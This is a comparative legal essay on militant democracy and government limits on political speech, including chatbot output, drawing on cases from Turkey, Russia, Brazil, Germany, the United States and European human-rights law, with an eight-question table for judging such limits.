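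Brazil is also a party to the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to seek and receive information and forbids prior censorship, with a narrow exception for protecting children. A rule that blocks an answer in advance, when both the provider and the user want it given, is hard to reconcile with that text. The government could reply that a company remains free to publish its own opinion of the candidates elsewhere, but the user would still be denied the answer they asked for.

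The court had milder options. It could have banned unrequested recommendations and paid placement in answers, and required chatbots to explain the order of any list and link to the official register of candidates. It could also have limited the rule to the campaign period and required providers to let outsiders test their chatbots for political bias. Voters who asked for advice would still have received it, along with ways to check it.

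## How powers to protect the state are used against opponents

Brazil's electoral court can choose which chatbot company to pursue, and critics of militant democracy expect officials to use that kind of discretion for their own benefit. They argue that powers created against the enemies of democracy eventually come to protect mainly whoever governs. A government can always reply that its opponents really are dangerous, so each case has to be examined to see whom the power protected and whether anybody could stop its use.

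### Turkey's party closures

Turkey's Constitutional Court has closed more than twenty parties since the 1960s. The constitution puts secularism and the indivisible unity of the state beyond challenge, so its protected core is much wider than that of Germany, where a party may campaign to abolish the federal states. In 1992 the court closed the Socialist Party, whose leader had proposed a federation of Turks and Kurds. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey in 1998 because it found the proposal compatible with democracy.

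Like the United Communist Party, most of the parties that won in Strasbourg had raised the Kurdish question. The Welfare Party's closure appears to be the only Turkish party closure that the Strasbourg judges upheld. But their rulings came late. The Democratic Society Party won its case in 2016, six years after Turkish judges had closed the party.

Turkey's power to close parties has at times protected a secular establishment of judges and generals against elected politicians, including those in government. The Welfare Party had led the government until a few months before it was closed. In 2008 the chief prosecutor tried to close the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP), accusing it of undermining secularism, although it had won nearly 47 per cent of the vote the year before. Six of the eleven judges voted for closure, one fewer than a 2001 amendment required, and the party lost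 half its state funding for a year instead.

After the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges within a day and arrested two members of the Constitutional Court. In 2021 the chief prosecutor applied to close the Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP), one of the AKP's main opponents and then the third-largest party in parliament, over alleged links with Kurdish militants. The AKP had itself narrowly escaped closure under the same power.

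### The crime of insulting the president

Article 299 of Turkey's Criminal Code punishes insults to the president with up to four years in prison. It belongs to a chapter on the symbols of the state and the honour of its institutions, and the government says it protects the dignity of the office. From 2014, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became president, to 2020, it led to about 160,000 investigations and nearly 13,000 convictions, according to justice ministry figures.

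One of those convicted was Vedat Şorli, who had shared a cartoon on Facebook of Barack Obama kissing Erdoğan, who was drawn in women's clothes. Şorli spent two months in custody and received a suspended sentence of eleven months and twenty days. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression. It held that a state may not use criminal law to give its head of state special protection from criticism. The court told Turkey to bring Article 299 into line with the Convention, but Turkey kept the article.

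### From fifty posts to a whole account

Four years later prosecutors applied the insult laws to a chatbot. In July 2025, after Grok had answered some questions in Turkish with abuse, an Ankara court blocked part of its output. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities identified about 50 posts that they said insulted Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. According to Yaman Akdeniz, one of the law professors who had challenged the YouTube ban, the order's stated purpose was to "protect public order", which is a ground for blocking under Turkey's internet law. A minister said the government would block Grok entirely if necessary.

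The order was narrow by Turkish standards, since it covered particular posts and left the chatbot available. xAI promised to remove inappropriate material, and a prosecutor in another country might well have objected to some of the same posts. But the European Court of Human Rights had already condemned the rule protecting the president in Şorli's case, and "public order" is a weak reason for removing mockery of a politician.

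By September a Turkish court had ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, citing national security and public order. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, reported that the order had not yet taken effect and that the public did not know which court had issued it. The news came from EngelliWeb, a project that tracks blocked sites. In two months the target had grown from 50 posts to everything the account might post, including answers that had nothing to do with the president.

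Judges are rarely involved when Turkey blocks web addresses. Nazli cites EngelliWeb's count of about 310,000 addresses blocked in 2024, of which courts blocked 938, the telecommunications regulator some 250,000 and the football federation more than 50,000. Even when a judge does decide, the review is weak. The court in the July case was Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*. Such courts have a single judge, and objections to their blocking orders go to another judge of the same kind, an arrangement the Venice Commission criticised in 2017. Two months before the July order, another court order had blocked the X account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed opposition candidate for president.

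### Russia's extremism laws

The Russian government presented its 2002 law on extremism as protection for the constitution and for peace between the country's many peoples and religions. Parts of it resemble German law, such as the ban on organisations that try to change the constitutional order by force. But since 2007 the law's definition of extremism has also covered inciting "social discord", even without a call for violence. In 2012 the Venice Commission criticised the definition as too broad and too vague.

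Officials have used that breadth against very different groups. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse to bear arms, in 2017. In June 2021 a Moscow court declared the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and his regional offices extremist after a closed hearing. Prosecutors had accused them of using liberal slogans to destabilise the country. Five days before the ruling, with a parliamentary election due that September, President Putin had signed a law that barred founders, staff and supporters of extremist organisations from standing for parliament, even for what they had done before a court applied the label.

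In 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement", which has no members or offices and so had nobody to defend it in court. Germany's NPD, by comparison, could challenge every quotation the state attributed to it.

Russia's extremism laws now apply to readers as well. Since September 2025, Russians have faced a fine for deliberately searching for material on the official list of extremist works. It is unclear whether asking a chatbot a question counts as a search, but the fear of a fine could make people less willing to ask.

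### How a court proves a hidden purpose

All these governments gave lawful reasons for their actions. Article 18 of the European Convention addresses false reasons by forbidding states to restrict rights for purposes other than those the Convention permits. It applies only together with another Convention right, such as liberty or freedom of assembly.

Hidden purposes are hard to prove because governments rarely admit them and many measures have mixed motives. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), a case brought by a former prime minister, the European Court of Human Rights held that if a measure has both a legitimate aim and a hidden one, the state breaches Article 18 only if the hidden one predominates. Judges can infer a hidden purpose from the context without direct evidence, but their inferences must leave no reasonable doubt. The court accepted that the authorities had arrested Merabishvili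 on genuine suspicion of crime. By nine votes to eight, it found that officials had later exploited his detention to question him secretly about a former president's bank accounts and another prime minister's death.

In *Navalnyy v. Russia* (2018), the judges concluded from a pattern of events that the real purpose of Navalny's arrests was to suppress political pluralism. Police had arrested him seven times at public gatherings between 2012 and 2014, and the government said that he had broken the rules on demonstrations. The judges found that the pretexts had become less plausible as he caused less disturbance, and they could find no legitimate aim for two of the arrests. Parliament had also been tightening the law on protests in the same years.

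*Demirtaş v. Turkey (No. 2)* (2020) concerned Selahattin Demirtaş, a leader of the HDP, whom Turkey detained in November 2016 on terrorism charges. The charges arose partly from his party's call for protests in 2014, during which dozens of people died. That was a serious reason on its face, but the European Court of Human Rights noted that he had been in custody during both a referendum on the president's powers and a presidential election. After a Turkish court ordered his release in 2019, prosecutors soon had him detained again over the same events under a different charge. The European Court found a violation of Article 18 and demanded his immediate release. He was still in prison in 2025, when it ruled against Turkey again.

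Evidence of a pattern would be easier to gather from a chatbot than from arrests. Anyone can send a model a thousand requests to criticise the government and a thousand to criticise the opposition, then compare the refusals to see which side a limit favours. Proving that an official intended the result would still require evidence such as the timing in Demirtaş's case.

### Lower Saxony's excluded candidates

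Some German states require candidates for mayor or district head to offer assurance that they will always uphold the free democratic basic order. Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2025) lists this among the conditions for mayors in Rhineland-Palatinate. The rule resembles a civil servant's duty of loyalty, because mayors run an administration. In August 2025, election committees in Rhineland-Palatinate and North Rhine-Westphalia excluded two AfD candidates for mayor, and courts upheld both decisions. Verfassungsblog's *Der Ausschluss von AfD-Bürgermeisterkandidaten vor der Wahl* (2025) describes the rulings as understandable but the subject as democratically sensitive.

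Lower Saxony already had the same condition. In April 2026 its parliament, with the votes of the Social Democrats and Greens, changed how officials check it. An election committee with factual grounds to doubt that a candidate meets the condition must now involve the authority that supervises local government. If the doubts remain, that authority may ask the state's domestic intelligence service for information, and the committee then decides. Niedersächsisches Innenministerium's *Landtag beschließt Änderung des Niedersächsischen Kommunalwahlgesetzes* (2026) quotes the interior minister, Daniela Behrens, calling the law a building block of militant democracy and saying it sets one standard for all candidates.

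The state government told Stephan Bothe, deputy leader of the AfD in Lower Saxony, in answer to a parliamentary question that doubts must rest on verifiable facts, such as documented public statements or proven support for an anti-constitutional organisation (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Praktische Umsetzung des Gesetzes zur Änderung des Niedersächsischen Kommunalwahlgesetzes*, 2026). Rumours are not enough. Parliament's legal service had found that the rule seriously interfered with the right to stand, but accepted it as proportionate after a review it had to carry out under heavy time pressure. The ministry was still finishing its guidance for the committees on 10 June, seven weeks before their deadline.

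On 29 July the committee in Lüneburg voted six to one to exclude Bothe from the race for district head. taz's *Zu rechts für lokale Spitzenämter* (2026) reports that committees barred at least four AfD candidates in all. They examined and admitted others, and did not examine some at all. This unevenness is troubling because the rule is meant to apply one standard, although the candidates may have said different things.

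The AfD called the exclusions political arbitrariness. ntv's *4 von 2.700* (2026) compares the four excluded candidates with about 2,700 AfD candidates, most of whom were able to stand. This comparison understates the scale of the intervention, because the total must include people seeking council seats, who do not face this check. Only a much smaller group was running for the top posts.

The AfD has a stronger point about who decides. Local parties and voter groups propose the committee members, so a candidate's rivals help to judge his loyalty. An AfD bill in the Niedersächsischer Landtag therefore called for an independent body. According to the Landtag's *Schriftlicher Bericht* (2026), the majority replied that committees decide doubtful cases in the candidate's favour, and the AfD also asked for a way to go to court before the vote. The journalist Tanit Koch points out that volunteers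 without legal training must answer hard constitutional questions on these committees. Fear of being overturned in court seems to have weighed heavily in one committee she describes, which admitted an AfD candidate in 2025 by five votes to two.

Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausschluss von AfD-Kandidaten* explains that candidates excluded from an election in Lower Saxony can challenge the decision only after the vote. Several went to court in August anyway, but all four missed the election on 13 September. In October, according to the far-right magazine Zuerst!'s *Gesinnungswillkür?* (2026), they filed objections demanding that the authorities annul and repeat their elections. Any ruling will come too late for the original campaign, though voters will have to vote again if the objections succeed.

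Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court who presided over the Wunsiedel ruling, warned of a "small party ban", as reported in *Ex-Verfassungsrichter warnt vor kleinem Parteiverbot der AfD* (2026). A committee that treats a leading role in the AfD as evidence of disloyalty can achieve part of a ban's effect with a few votes and no ruling from the Federal Constitutional Court. The state can answer that the excluded men remain free to campaign, publish and stand for councils, but that answer holds only as long as committees judge what a candidate has personally said and done. Papier has taken a side in the wider dispute. In September he also called a ban on the AfD politically unwise and said it had no chance of success, according to ntv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026).

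### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has no doctrine of militant democracy, but its federal government has also begun to set conditions on the political content of AI. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and neutral, and that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

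The government justifies the order on grounds of accuracy. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but need not buy ones that sacrifice truth to an agenda. A customer is entitled to want correct answers, and few people would object if an agency refused to buy a model that gets history wrong.

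The order's neutrality principle is not entirely neutral. It gives DEI, along with related ideas such as systemic racism, as its example of dogma, but gives no example from the political right. An agency could therefore treat a model's mention of discrimination as ideology while ignoring a slant towards the president.

The implementing rules are milder. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to write the principles into contracts and update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Companies can comply largely through disclosure, for example by supplying documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers. The order even lets a developer build in ideological judgments if users can readily see them. The penalty is more serious. A company that breaches the terms and does not correct the fault can lose the contract and have to pay for its system's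 removal.

No court appears to have ruled on the order. A challenger would have to show that it reaches beyond what the government buys. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not require organisations it funds to adopt its opinions as their own. A company could sell agencies a separate version of its model and leave the public one unchanged. But separate training is expensive, so some companies may prefer to adjust the model that everybody uses, and the government would then have changed the answers the public receives without ordering it.

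If officials made that demand directly, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) would apply. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, allegedly told insurers after a school shooting that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA, the gun-rights group. Vullo argued that the NRA's insurance schemes were illegal, and some were. A unanimous Supreme Court held that an official still may not use her power over companies to punish or suppress someone else's advocacy. Judges ask whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action, considering the official's tone and authority and how the company understood the message.

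Under that test, an official may call a chatbot biased, but may not hint that the government will investigate the company or cancel its contract unless the answers change. Missouri's attorney general came close to violating the test, and may have violated it, when he threatened companies over their chatbots' answers about Trump. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court also rejected the idea that government may "un-bias" private expression.

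Enforcing the rule is harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court dismissed a case about federal pressure on social media because the users could not trace the removal of their posts to particular officials. A chatbot user would have even more trouble showing such a link. In 2025 an appeals court rejected the NRA's claim for damages, holding that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

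### When the powers drift

Powers to protect the state do not always expand over time. Germany's became narrower in 2017, when the Federal Constitutional Court adopted the potentiality rule. Turkey's protected different people at different times. When Romania annulled its presidential election, the governing parties, whose candidate had missed the run-off, got a second chance at the presidency but lost again.

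In the worst cases, officials did not have to show a danger to democracy before they acted, and judges were in no position to refuse them. Turkish law protects the president as a person, and Russian law covers discord that threatens nobody. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court could still hear a prosecutor's case against the government and decide it by a fixed majority, but the judges who ruled on Navalny's foundation could hardly have decided for him.

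German judges limited militant-democracy powers when they annulled the *Compact* ban and stopped the intelligence service from classifying the whole AfD as extremist. The judicial check is weaker in Lower Saxony, where committees act first and the courts rule only after the vote. Lower Saxony's system is also the most likely to come under different political control. The AfD now leads the government of Saxony-Anhalt, and if that state copied Lower Saxony's procedure, officials answering to an AfD minister could end up advising committees on which of the party's opponents were loyal to the constitution.

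## Which safeguards separate legitimate from illegitimate limits

A government that limits political speech cannot choose who will apply the limit after the next election. International courts and expert bodies have therefore set out safeguards meant to work whoever is in office. They wrote these safeguards for parties, speakers and websites, so several need adjusting for AI systems. The safeguards can be put as eight questions to ask about any limit, whether it is a German criminal statute or China's standard for chatbots.

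### Safeguards for banning a party

The Venice Commission's *Guidelines on the Prohibition and Dissolution of Political Parties and Analogous Measures*, published in January 2000, allow a state to ban a party only if the party uses or advocates violence to overthrow the democratic constitutional order. Proposing a peaceful change to the constitution is not grounds for a ban. The Venice Commission also expects a government to assess, before going to court, whether the party is a real danger and whether a milder measure would deal with it.

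German law is looser because the Federal Constitutional Court refused to limit Article 21 to violent parties. The Commission has since moved closer to the German position. In *The Status of, and the Measures Concerning, Successor Parties of Political Parties* (2026), a brief for Moldova's Constitutional Court, it wrote that the grounds for dissolving a party must relate to "core anti-democratic conduct", which covers more than violence. But at the same session it adopted *Freedom of Expression, Prohibition of Hate Speech and Promotion of Pluralism* (2026), which insists that people must remain free to promote even radical constitutional change if they do not use violence. Neither document settles whether a peaceful campaign to abolish elections is radical change or anti-democratic conduct, the question that divides militant democrats and their critics.

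The Moldovan brief also addresses precision. A 2025 law lets Moldovan courts dissolve successors to parties already declared unconstitutional. It lists signs of succession, such as shared leaders, money and ideology, and ends the list with "any other relevant circumstances". The Venice Commission accepted this open-ended wording, provided that judges weigh the signs together and explain their conclusion. Most of the signs count against a new party for only three to five years. However, the Commission objected to making dissolution mandatory for successor parties, since proportionality requires milder options. The German ban clause is open to the same objection.

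The *Guidelines on Political Party Regulation* (2020), by the Venice Commission and the human-rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE/ODIHR), require an independent court to decide every party ban. For lesser restrictions, they allow review by a court in the final instance. A limit on a chatbot is much less drastic than a party ban, so later court review could be enough, as long as someone can actually obtain it.

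Because campaigns leave little time for review, the Venice Commission accepts that officials must react quickly to unlawful speech, but it still requires an impartial body and an appeal, so that politicians cannot silence an opponent merely by making an accusation. Lower Saxony's election committees do badly on impartiality because a candidate's rivals help to choose their members.

### The Rabat threshold

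In October 2012, experts whom the UN human-rights office (OHCHR) had brought together in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action on incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) reproduces it. The experts had found a common pattern in which states left serious incitement unpunished and used vague incitement laws against minorities. They proposed that courts examine six things before treating speech as a crime:

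- the social and political context
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- the speaker's intent, for which negligence and recklessness are not enough
- the content and form of the speech, including how direct it was
- its reach
- the likelihood that it would lead to action against the target group, and how soon.

The United Nations later told its field staff that speech is criminal incitement only if it meets all six criteria.

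A chatbot's private answer would almost never meet the Rabat threshold, because the chatbot has no standing or intent and its audience is one person. If the user posts the answer, a court can examine the user's standing, intent and reach as it would for any other speaker. An operator who sends the same text from ten thousand accounts could meet the intent and reach criteria, but a prosecutor would still have to show a reasonable probability that the text would lead to action. This requirement makes the Rabat threshold closer to *Brandenburg* than to the German potentiality rule.

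The Rabat Plan of Action does not apply directly to anti-democratic advocacy, because a call to abolish elections need not attack any ethnic or religious group. Its test is still a sensible minimum, because the Covenant obliges states to prohibit incitement to hatred but not arguments against elections. A state that required less proof to punish those arguments would set a lower bar for the optional prohibition than for the mandatory one. A militant democrat could reply, following Learned Hand's formula, that losing democracy is so grave that a lower probability of harm should be enough. The Rabat Plan makes no such allowance, and it treats criminal penalties as a last resort.

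The UN Human Rights Committee adds two limits that protect opposition in particular. States may not use the Covenant's permitted restrictions to suppress advocacy of multi-party democracy, and the law should not punish an insult more severely because its target is a head of state.

### What went wrong when states blocked websites

The closest precedents for a filter are the European Court of Human Rights' judgments on website blocking. In late 2012, readers of Vladimir Kharitonov's Russian site about electronic publishing told him they could no longer open it. The telecoms regulator had blocked the site's internet address to suppress "The Rastaman Tales", a collection of folk stories about cannabis hosted at the same address.

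In *Case of Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over a website block because the statute gave too little protection, even though Russia argued that the regulator had followed it exactly. The regulator did not have to check who else used the IP address or estimate the damage. No court or other independent body approved the block, and nobody warned the owners of other sites. A public register gave the date and number of the decision but not its text, its reasons or how to appeal. The Russian judges considered only whether the regulator had obeyed the letter of the law.

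The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak research group that intervened in the case, counted about 6.5 million blocked internet resources in Russia in June 2017. By its count, 97 per cent of them were lawful and had been blocked only as a side effect of blocking forbidden material. Filters for rare unlawful conversations have the same problem of blocking lawful material.

Russia also pointed out that private internet companies had carried out the block. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state must ensure a blocking order strictly targets illegal content, however the order is carried out. By the same reasoning, a state that orders an AI company to filter political answers cannot blame the company if the filter also blocks lawful ones.

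Turkey made a different mistake in the earlier Yıldırım case, where a judge had approved the block on Google Sites. The telecoms authority said there was no other way to suppress one page that insulted the memory of Atatürk, and the Turkish court agreed without looking for a narrower method. In a separate opinion, one of the Strasbourg judges listed what a blocking law needs, including a time limit, notice with reasons and a right of appeal.

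Two rulings from the same day as Kharitonov's concern political content. In *Case of OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, the authorities had blocked opposition media outlets' entire websites without saying which articles were unlawful, so the owners did not know what to remove. In the other case, the Russian courts refused to lift a block even after the site's owner had deleted the banned e-book. Site owners can comply with a limit only if it identifies the unlawful content and ends once they remove it.

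### Telling the user

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users procedural rights against platforms. A service that removes or demotes a user's post must explain which facts it relied on, which law or term the post broke, whether software was involved, and how to challenge the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they may not decide them by software alone. The user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body or to court. An authority that orders a removal must explain why the content is illegal and limit the order to the territory where it is necessary.

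These duties concern material that users supply, so the duty to give reasons probably does not cover a chatbot's refusal. Platforms must also send their reasons to a public database, where researchers can count them, and this idea is more valuable for AI. If chatbot providers published how often each political rule caused a refusal, without revealing users' words, outsiders could see a bias that no single user would notice.

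### Eight questions and five cases

The table applies the questions that follow from these sources. The German column describes a hypothetical case in which a prosecutor charges someone who posted a chatbot's glorification of Nazi rule. The other columns describe existing rules or orders.

| Question | Germany: Nazi glorification | Brazil: voting advice | South Korea: deepfakes | Turkey: Grok order, July 2025 | China: chatbot standard |
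|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule public and precise? | Yes | Public, but "indirect" favouring is vague | Mostly | Vague: "public order" | Exact numbers, vague categories |
| Does an independent court decide, and when? | Yes, before any penalty | Yes, afterwards, but the same court wrote the rule | Officials can fine first | One judge; another of the same kind hears objections | No |
| Who must prove what? | The prosecutor proves the offence | Nobody has to justify a refusal | Officials prove the use of AI, not deception | The authorities point to the posts | The company proves that it complies |
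| Is there a danger threshold? | A weak one | No | No | No | No |
| Does it bind the government's friends too? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly: it shields the president | No |
| May one still criticise those in office and seek lawful change? | Yes | Yes, but chatbots may not criticise candidates | Yes, by other means | Not if a judge finds an insult | No |
| Is the user told? | Yes, as a defendant | Not about refusals | Yes, if fined | No known duty | There is a complaints channel |
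| Does the limit expire? | No | No | Yes, after each vote | No end date reported | No |

The German statute requires a disturbance of the public peace, but this threshold is weak because judges can usually presume one once the prosecutor has proved the other elements of the offence. Brazil's president was a candidate in 2026, so a rule against disfavouring any candidate stopped chatbots from criticising the head of state, though everyone else still could. The Chinese complaints channel comes from the 2023 Measures, which also require providers to publish how long they take to respond.

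Counting the favourable answers would be a poor way to judge the cases. Almost none of them has a danger threshold, so that question barely distinguishes a democracy from a one-party state. Only South Korea does well on expiry, even though its ban is long. Judging by speed would wrongly favour the Ankara court, which acted against Grok almost at once, over the German judges, who took more than three years to decide the NPD case. Even narrowness can mislead, because Turkey's July order covered about 50 posts, while Brazil's rule covers every future answer about a candidate.

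The safeguards that governments cite do not reliably separate legitimate from illegitimate limits either. All five governments can produce a published text, and Russia's regulator had one when it blocked Kharitonov's website. A court order is better evidence because a judge can refuse it, but Turkish judges approved both the Google Sites block and the order against Grok without the weighing that the European Court of Human Rights requires. China's cap on chatbot refusals serves the state's mandate as well as the user. The same cap would do more good in Brazil, where the Meta chatbot that told people almost nothing in March would have exceeded it.

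### The questions that separate the cases

Turkey and China differ from the other three on whether the rule applies to the government's allies, and on whether people may still criticise those in office and seek lawful change. These two questions should come first because getting them wrong undermines the other safeguards. Voters can replace a government that writes a clumsy deepfake law, and the next government can repeal it, but voters are less able to replace a government if the law hides its faults from them.

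A limit that formally binds everyone can still favor one side. Turkey's crime of insulting the president would protect a president of any party, but in practice it always helps whoever holds the office. One test is whether the people who made a rule would still want it if they lost the next election. Brazil's rule probably passes, since a ban on recommendations helps a challenger as much as a president. The test cannot be applied to the Chinese standard, because the party it protects does not compete for power.

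The word "lawful" is harder to apply. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that abolish democracy, so a German campaign to abolish elections seeks unlawful change, whereas an American could propose the same thing as a constitutional amendment. If each state decides which changes are lawful, China can argue that ending one-party rule is unlawful too. The UN Human Rights Committee rules out that argument by protecting advocates of multi-party democracy. A state may put equal citizenship and free elections beyond challenge, because nobody can lawfully replace a government without them, but it may not protect the people or party in power in the same way.

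A rule can pass both questions and still restrict too much, and the remaining questions help identify what to change. South Korea could shorten its ban to the last few days before an election, when the UN Human Rights Committee also accepts limits on opinion polls, and Brazil could limit its ban to unrequested advice. Both could require some proof of deception or interference with the vote, and neither would have to abandon its aim.

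The German case looks best in the table partly because of how the state enforces the law. If a government ordered chatbot providers to filter the same content, several favourable answers in the German column would become unfavourable, even though the statute's wording would be the same. Court review of the filter could make some of them favourable again, but it could not easily limit the filter to published glorification, because the filter acts before anyone knows whether the user will publish.

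A rule against automated campaigns to abolish elections would have a better chance of being upheld. It could apply to every operator, exempt private answers and require proof of scale, coordination and a realistic prospect of success. German judges could probably accept such a rule, but American judges would not as long as it singled out one opinion. A cap on automation that applied regardless of opinion would avoid that objection and make most of the other questions easier to answer.

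### Whether procedure only dresses up a political choice

Sceptics can object that these safeguards make a political decision look respectable. Somebody still chooses what belongs to the protected core, which party to accuse and when. The AfD's rivals dominate the two legislative chambers that elect Germany's constitutional judges. Russia's blocking law also had procedural steps, including a notice to the hosting company and a public register, yet it blocked millions of innocent sites. Heinze's doubts about neutral definitions of extremism apply equally to neutral procedures for identifying it.

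This is partly true. The two questions that best separate the cases are substantive, not procedural. They reflect a preference for governments that people can criticise and remove, and due process cannot produce that preference.

But procedure constrains officials if it sometimes stops them from imposing the limits they choose. The Bundesrat failed to get the NPD banned, the German interior ministry lost the *Compact* case, and Turkey's chief prosecutor could not close the AKP in 2008. Researchers can test the sceptic's claim by looking for such defeats elsewhere. A long run of government victories doesn't prove that the judges are obedient, since careful officials may bring only strong cases. Such a run is more suspicious when officials bring thousands of weak cases. Defeats in court are also weaker evidence of this constraint if the state has already got what it wanted, as when four AfD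 candidates missed their election in Lower Saxony.

Rules set before a dispute, as Marcia recommends, also constrain the judges. Romania's judges could have been just as convinced of the manipulation under such a rule, but they would have had to say which threshold the campaign had crossed.

### Whether outsiders impose one model of democracy

Another objection is that the test comes from Strasbourg, Venice and Geneva, and that countries with other histories should not have to pass it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accepted part of this in 2002, noting that states impose different sanctions for identical situations, from financial restrictions to dissolution, because their histories and levels of tolerance differ. The European Court of Human Rights also leaves governments some latitude when it judges whether a restriction is necessary.

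The outside bodies disagree with one another enough that it is hard to speak of a single imposed model. The UN Human Rights Committee does not give states that latitude when it judges whether a restriction is necessary. It also considers laws that punish opinions about historical facts incompatible with the Covenant, although in 1996 it upheld a French conviction for denying the gas chambers because of the harm to Jewish people. The European Court of Human Rights usually gives Holocaust denial no protection. A French judgment over Grok's posts would therefore have firmer support in European law than in the Committee's general rule. The German law on glorifying Nazi rule is somewhat easier to defend under that rule, since it punishes approval of a regime and not a mistaken account of what happened.

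The bodies share a much narrower standard, which Turkey accepted by ratifying both the Covenant and the European Convention. The objection has more legal force in China's case, since China has not ratified the Covenant, and the Committee's general comments do not bind even the states that have. But even if China rejects the outside standard, its own still has a problem, because it leaves the judgement to citizens whose chatbots may not give them the opposing case.
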